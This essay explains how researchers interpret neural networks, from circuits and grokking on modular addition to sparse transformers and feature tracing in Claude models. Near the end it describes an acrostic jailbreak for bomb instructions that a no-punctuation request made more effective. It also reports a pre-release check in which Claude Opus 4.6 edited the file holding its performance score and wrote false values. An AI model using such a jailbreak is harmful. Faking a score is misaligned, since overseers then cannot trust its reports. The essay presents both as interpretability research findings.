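| With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

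"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete question, a computer can check a proposed solution fast, but nobody knows a method that finds one fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete question, even checking a proposed solution seems to need a long search. For example, to confirm that three answers on a form settle the decision, a computer may have to try every way of filling in the rest. For a #P-complete question, the task is to count the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one.

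The first question in the table is close to what a refused borrower wants to know, and it is hard only for the network. This supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain, but each of them also has a hard question of its own. The comparison also measures work relative to the size of the model, and a tree may have to be enormous to do what a small network does. For example, a tree needs 2³⁰ end points, more than a billion, to decide whether an odd number of 30 answers are "yes", while a network can do it with 30 hidden units and fewer than a thousand parameters.

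In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find a network's circuits, which are subsets of its units that reproduce its output when the other units are switched off. Deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size for one input is NP-complete, and they found no easier version of the problem in which the circuit must work for all inputs. Many of the problems they studied stay hard even when the network is shallow or narrow, or when an approximate answer is enough.

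They also found useful problems that are easy to solve. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it cannot do without. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units and gives a different output when all of them are off. If an engineer switches the units off one at a time in a fixed order, the output must go wrong at some point, and the units still on just before that point form such a circuit. The engineer can find such a point by repeated halving in about seven tests, whereas a search for the smallest circuit might have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. The circuit may contain many units that contribute nothing, but this method identifies one that matters.

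### More than one explanation can fit

A successful search may still turn up several answers. The following network decides whether exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes", with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The score is 2 if exactly one input is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and any score above 0.5 counts as "yes". With h₃ and h₄ switched off, h₁ and h₂ still get all four cases right, and they seem to test for "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". With h₁ and h₂ switched off instead, h₃ and h₄ also get all four cases right, but by testing for "at least one, but not both". Each pair is a circuit that fully reproduces the decision, but the pairs share no units and suggest different methods.

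Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found the same thing systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical tasks such as this one, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They then applied two strategies common in mechanistic interpretability. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. Dozens of different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have many interpretations. The second starts from a possible algorithm and looks for activations that match its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

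Part of this ambiguity comes from the tests rather than the network. In the example above, both pairs of units work at once and agree, which an engineer can confirm by switching off each pair in turn. A test that requires only that a circuit reproduce the output would accept either pair alone as a complete explanation. Stricter tests would reject more candidates, though nobody has shown that they would always leave exactly one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and change what the network does.

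Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few of them. Shi and colleagues describe results showing that such methods can recover the true features under certain assumptions about the data, as well as a 2025 analysis in which this worked only when the features were extremely sparse. In another study they cover, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A plausible list of features therefore doesn't prove that the network uses those features. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that, in deep learning generally, several plausible explanations may fit one behaviour and many of them come after the fact.

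### Ordinary programs face the same limits

None of these results separates networks from ordinary software. The best-known NP-complete problem is to decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a condition built from "and", "or" and "not" true. A programmer could type such a condition in a single line of code. If the loan program had one with hundreds of variables, it could be very hard to determine whether the program ever refuses anyone. A network can imitate such a condition unit by unit, so the same difficulty arises in networks.

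Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no procedure, however slow, can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program ever prints "refused". Any program could be changed to print "refused" only when it finishes, by removing any such message and adding one as its last line. The procedure could then be used on the changed program to find out whether the original ever finishes. Turing's work of 1936 had already shown that no general method can do that.

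Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass. A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, and there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so in principle a computer could settle any question about the outputs by trying every input, which is not possible for programs in general. This is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. A chatbot also runs the forward pass repeatedly and may write and run its own programs, which makes it more like a general program.

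Both kinds of result concern every possible program or network, including the hardest to analyze. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about a particular program, and reading the two conditions in the loan program shows exactly whom it refuses. Software that searches for solutions to logical formulas regularly handles industrial ones with hundreds of thousands of variables. Researchers have also fully worked out how some small trained networks do modular addition. The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they leave open how hard a particular commercial model is to explain.

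Programmers can avoid the awkward cases by splitting a complicated condition into named steps, and a colleague can send back code that nobody can follow. Ordinary training doesn't favor parameters that people can understand, because it adjusts them only to reduce the loss or raise the reward. Developers could change the objective. When Elhage and colleagues penalized the hidden activations of their toy networks, superposition disappeared, but the loss went up. They expected a large increase in loss for language models, which have to handle many rare features, such as people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens.

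## Small networks whose learned method was worked out in full

If a task is small enough, researchers can train a network on it and check their explanation of how it works against every possible input. Modular addition, which has become the standard example, wraps around as hours do on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7.

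### The late jump

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a modular arithmetic table, then tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, and the symbols themselves didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that they stood for quantities.

On division with a modulus of 97, one network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the half of the table it had not been trained on until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect there only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking. It looked as if the network had first memorised its examples and then found a general method, but nobody could tell from the accuracy figures what that method was.

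Power and colleagues found one hint when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition. The numbers formed a loop that could be followed by repeatedly adding 8.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads (units that each carry out attention), 512 neurons and more than 220,000 parameters. The modulus was 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

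The network represents each number as a position on a circle. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k, the frequency, is the number of full turns the positions make as a goes from 0 to 113. The activations hold the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the values for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

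sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The results are the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over several frequencies k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to show every score. For 5 + 4, each candidate c gets cos(2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7):

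| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer, 2, scores 1 at every frequency. Its neighbour 3 scores 0.62 at the first frequency and lower at the other two. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113 and only one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could put it ahead. The trained network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

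A programmer would have written one line:

```
c = (a + b) % 113
```

Nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry or chose the number 14. The method suits a transformer, which has no built-in operation for taking remainders and starts with symbols in no particular order. But the training code doesn't specify the method, so Nanda and colleagues had to discover it by studying the trained network.

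### How they checked the account

The first evidence was that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. The waves alone could have been a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account in several other ways. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a short formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

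They also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

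The account is still an approximation. The sum of cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in the output scores, and 79 neurons do not fit the simple formulas well. But replacing the network's own scores with the cosine sum lowered the loss, so what the account leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

Understanding the finished network let Nanda and colleagues explain part of its training. They measured how well it would have done at each stage with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump in accuracy, which came between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes as the memorised answers faded. They attribute the fading to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter a little at each step and so favours a method that works with smaller parameters.

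A method that works for one task may not help with the next. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this use of waves is specific to modular addition. Networks trained on modular multiplication long looked much harder to interpret because they seemed to use all frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had been searching for the waves that suit addition. An analysis using the waves that suit multiplication found that only a few frequencies mattered and that the network was adding exponents.

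For example, with a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying 5 by 4 gives 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so this is the same as 3³, or 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that the two tasks are the same apart from the names of the symbols, but the multiplication networks were still poorly understood for several years. A network can seem hard to explain because nobody has found the right way to describe it.

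### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn the same addition table, in this case modulo 59, in different ways. One of their networks had ordinary attention and used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that it weighted all positions equally. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then used a different method, which they called the pizza.

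The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This method needs only absolute values, which neurons with a cutoff at zero can easily produce, whereas the clock method has to multiply activations.

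The two methods leave different patterns in the scores. Under the pizza, the score for a candidate c at frequency k is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 gets 0.90, but the right answer to 6 + 3, which is also 2, gets only 0.22. Under the clock, both get 1. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, against about 75 percent for the clock formula.

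The pizza method works poorly for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. The network compensated by using several circles at once. It correctly answered 32.8 percent of the pairs with one circle, 91.4 percent with three, and all of them with six.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. The networks mostly used the clock when attention was above a certain strength, and the pizza when it was below. That threshold was higher in wider networks. Their explanation is that widening a network helps the layers that handle the pizza's steps more than it helps attention. So the developers' design choices strongly influenced which method the networks learned, although no one chose the method.

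These two methods account for only some of the networks. By a strict test, the numbers formed circles in about 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In others, they lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these cases for later. The outputs don't show which method a network uses, because networks that answer all 3,481 possible questions correctly can still use different methods. Two programmers may solve a task differently too, but a colleague can read their code to see how.

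### Starting from a written program

Researchers can also write the method first and then turn it into a network. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to transformer layers.

One program calculates, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, the channel between layers holds 14 labeled numbers. Twelve describe the input, such as which letter is present. The thirteenth, "is_x", is 1 if the current letter is x and 0 otherwise, and the last, "frac_prevs", holds the answer. A neuron layer fills in "is_x", and an attention head then averages it over the positions so far.

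Another program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. Its network compares each number with the others to find its place in the order, and a second attention head moves it there. Lindner and colleagues can explain what a weight in this network is for by pointing to a line of the program. Yet the network consists of matrices of numbers and runs in the same way as any other transformer. A system is therefore not opaque merely because it has numbers in place of instructions.

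These networks are tiny, which is a possible objection, but Lindner and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of training. They used gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting parameters in training, to compress a compiled network into fewer dimensions. The only weights they trained were those in the matrix that does the compressing. They trained the compressed network to match the original both in its answers and layer by layer.

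Lindner and colleagues found that the letter-counting network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. When they compressed it to 8, it dropped the letters the program does not need and stored some of the other features in superposition. The sorting network changed more. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the activations in its layers no longer closely matched the original's. The written program had recorded a number's new place by switching on one of several slots, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the place as a single quantity. They warned that the compiler's labels could no longer serve as an exact guide.

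In this case, even a small amount of training made the labels unreliable, although the network kept doing its task. Lindner and colleagues soon found the change because they knew the original network. A network trained from random numbers has no earlier labelled version to compare it with.

People could still use the written program to explain a compiled network even if it had no labels and its channels were mixed together, but a network trained from scratch has no such program. These experiments suggest that networks are opaque largely because of how people obtain the parameters, and much less because the parameters are numbers.

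Compiling a program into a network does not help explain chatbots, because somebody first has to write the program. Lindner and colleagues expect that no one will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. They think it is mainly useful for testing interpretability tools on networks whose workings are already known. They treat success on these networks as a minimum requirement, because a tool that passes may still fail on a trained model.

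### Training with very few connections

A different kind of training might produce networks that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so training was less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

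The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each of which required choosing between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well. They left a part out of the circuit by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit from the full model severely harmed performance.

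One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark, single or double, has to match the opening one. The circuit that does this is almost as easy to follow as the loan program. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar small parts, and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the text has to end.

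Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because lists in Python can contain other lists. A programmer would add one to a counter at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket. The network instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1. But two in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one.

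Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause mistakes, and the complete model did make mistakes on them. It also made mistakes when a comment before the list contained an unmatched bracket. Long lists caused the same kind of mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they had not built the explanation to fit that fault.

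Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took roughly a day's work. They were confident about the circuit for quotation marks but only "reasonably confident" about the one for brackets. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Sparse models, though easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser made it more readable but worse at predicting code. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both readability and prediction. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect this approach ever to produce a competitive model.

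Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations from one model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

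### Follow-up work in 2026

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits may not reflect what the models compute. A circuit can do a task on its own without being the model's whole method, as in the earlier example with two pairs of units. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test was an imperfect measure of whether a circuit reflects the model's computation. The correct prediction about long lists supports their account of the bracket circuit, but it is not evidence for their accounts of the other circuits.

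In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A typical rule might be "the current token is a number from 200 upwards". They then checked the rule on text that hadn't been used to write it.

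About 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a short rule that reliably described when the weight matters. The figure was 9.6 percent for a sparse model trained on simple stories, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent for two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case roughly 85 percent of the sampled nonzero weights had no such rule. For weights that do have one, one would still have to work out what the weight does when it matters.

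Other researchers have looked for ways to make models sparse with less computation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of positions that attention draws on in a model that is already trained. The model predicted text as well as before, and its circuits became much simpler, but the method leaves the other weights alone. However, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a trained image model divided the weights more clearly into groups without doing the same for the computation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limitations of weight-sparse models.

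### Why small tasks may be a special case

Researchers who studied small networks trained on modular addition already knew the exact rule that determines every right answer, and they knew the mathematics of circles and waves well enough to recognise it in the activations. Nobody has a comparable rule for what makes a summary good or a reply helpful. The researchers could also run the networks on every possible input, which is impractical for a language model.

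A network that does one small task also has fewer parts to examine. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. In a model with many abilities, the same weight may contribute to several of them, so a correct account of what it does in one task may leave out what it does in others. Gao and colleagues expect that, even if their approach scales well, circuits for complex behaviour will be so large that people may need automated tools to understand them.

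The published successes are also mostly on tasks that have a short solution. Power and colleagues trained networks on the formula x³ + xy² + y with a modulus of 97. Even after seeing 95 percent of the table, the networks never learned to apply the formula to new pairs within the training time allowed. As far as the researchers could tell, these networks had only memorised their examples. Someone who analysed one might find no method much shorter than the table itself.

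A language model probably contains both general methods and a lot of memorised material, such as names and dates, and no one knows the proportions. Gao and colleagues, like Lillicrap and Kording, think that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would still help researchers find particular mechanisms, but no explanation of the whole model could be as short as the one for modular addition.

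## What researchers find inside large language models

Researchers have to study large language models using samples of text. They record a model's activations while it processes a prompt, look for features in the recordings, and change some of the activations to see how this affects the output. When they find several parts that affect one another, they describe them together as a circuit.

Researchers need to change a model's activations as well as record them, because a recording can't show what causes what. An activation that rises whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge might have no effect on what the model writes. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, showing that the feature influenced the output.

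### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

To find features spread over many neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the model's recorded activations. It turns each activation pattern x into a much longer list of numbers f, one per candidate feature, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W and b are the autoencoder's own parameters, and each d is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature. In a basic version, training adjusts all of these to reduce

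|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term penalises errors in the copy, and the other term penalises heavy use of features. Researchers choose λ to set the strength of the second penalty.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why the penalty is useful. The directions were (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. If the neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87, B at strength 1 rebuilds these values exactly, but so does a mixture of A at 1, B at 2 and C at 1. The penalty is λ for B alone and 4λ for the mixture, so training favours B alone.

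The autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and work out what they have in common. They now use language models for much of this labelling. According to Amodei, his company, Anthropic, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature the company found stands for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them, though nobody can count the features still missing.

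### A circuit in GPT-2 small

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one natural ability of a language model from beginning to end. They believed it was the largest such attempt until then. The model was GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

The task was to supply the missing name at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and many similar prompts. The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for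 the same model, so the figure probably depends on the prompts and the scoring method.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar with 26 of its 144 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
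| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each sentence, they made another with three unrelated names and ran the model on both. They then copied one head's activations from the run with unrelated names into the original run, but only along the path to the part they were studying. If the gap between the model's scores for the two original names shrank, that head had been widening it. Three heads near the end of the model had a large effect. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully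 to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The same method, applied to the name movers, identified the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention. These heads mostly pass on the position of "John" in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output began doing so. Researchers now call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

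Self-repair makes it risky to judge a part of a model by removing it. Deleting the refusal line from the loan program shows what the line did, because the program stops refusing people. But someone who only switched off the language model's name movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

The circuit did well in some tests and badly in others. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' activations with averages, the circuit preserved 87 percent of the gap. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the researchers chose the heads at random or by role, but when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap. The model was therefore using something that the circuit left out. They had also not analysed the layers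 of neurons between the attention layers, and removing all but the first of these layers destroyed the ability.

Wang and colleagues' account led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

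### Following the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

By 2025 researchers could follow some of the steps in a commercial model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of the model's layers of neurons. Their transcoder used 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given prompt.

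Researchers replace the neurons with these features to build a replacement model that roughly imitates Claude. For one prompt and one output token, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers other features and the output. They draw the result as a graph, remove the weak links and group features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues turned groups of features up or down in Claude and recorded the effect. They chose the labels and groups before measuring anything, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the result.

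In their introductory example, Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", which it could have memorised as a single association. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, while suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital.

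The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". Swapping features gives stronger evidence than removing a part, because the researchers could predict which wrong answer should appear. The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, which contribute to the original answer alongside the two-step route.

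*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives another example, in which Claude completed a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had set out to show that the model does not plan its rhymes, and expected it to write word by word and settle on a rhyme at the end.

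When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same features affected earlier words, including the "like" before "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder missed the relevant features.

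The graph for 36 + 59 shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

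The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. No programmer decided that the model should use the same part for bibliographies and arithmetic, and it is hard to see how anyone could have guessed this from the outputs.

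Some of the graphs also help explain why a usually accurate system sometimes makes things up, which was Amodei's question. A group of features that promotes saying "I can't answer" is active by default when Claude talks to a user, and features for familiar names suppress it. Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. It can make a similar mistake without interference if it recognises a name but has learned little else about the person.

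### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person could sometimes spot an important step within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, though the tests took additional time. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

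Each graph also explains only one token. At two hours per token, a 300-token answer would take 600 hours to study, or about 15 working weeks. Many tokens are routine and nobody would study them all, but a person who wants to know why a model summarised a document in a certain way may not know in advance which tokens matter.

The method takes the attention patterns from the real model and does not try to explain them. This can hide the most interesting step. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", the word "opposite" seems to lead to the answer "large" by changing what the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show. The graphs also contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret. These stand for the part of Claude's activations that the transcoder failed to reproduce. And because the graphs include only active features, they can't show why something did not happen.

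One case shows that an incomplete graph can still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a request for bomb-making instructions in which the word "bomb" was hidden in the first letters of other words. Claude started to comply and refused only when it began a new sentence. The graph showed that separate features supplied the letters, and that Claude had not combined them into a representation of the word before writing it. It also showed that features for new sentences promoted the refusal, so the researchers asked Claude not to use punctuation, which made the trick somewhat more effective. The graph did not include how a new sentence allows a refusal, because that step depends on attention.

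### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that looks only for activation patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text, instead of trying to list every feature.

To find these patterns, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They average these rates of change over a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one text, and collect them in a matrix J, known in calculus as a Jacobian. To read the activations h of a layer, they calculate

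softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method, called the J-lens, produces a ranked list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers "8" without mentioning a spider, but a pattern for "spider" appears inside the model partway through the forward pass. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so four different calculations must have been using the same pattern.

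These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. They also replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can therefore reveal a step in a chain of reasoning, but it shows little of how the model produces ordinary sentences, which is most of what the model does.

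Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters. The company invited several specialists to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them was Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now heads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with public parameters. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example.

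The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. It produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Nobody knows what determines which concepts enter this small set.

### Detecting problems and explaining models

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The J-lens is a step towards that goal. In a check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output.

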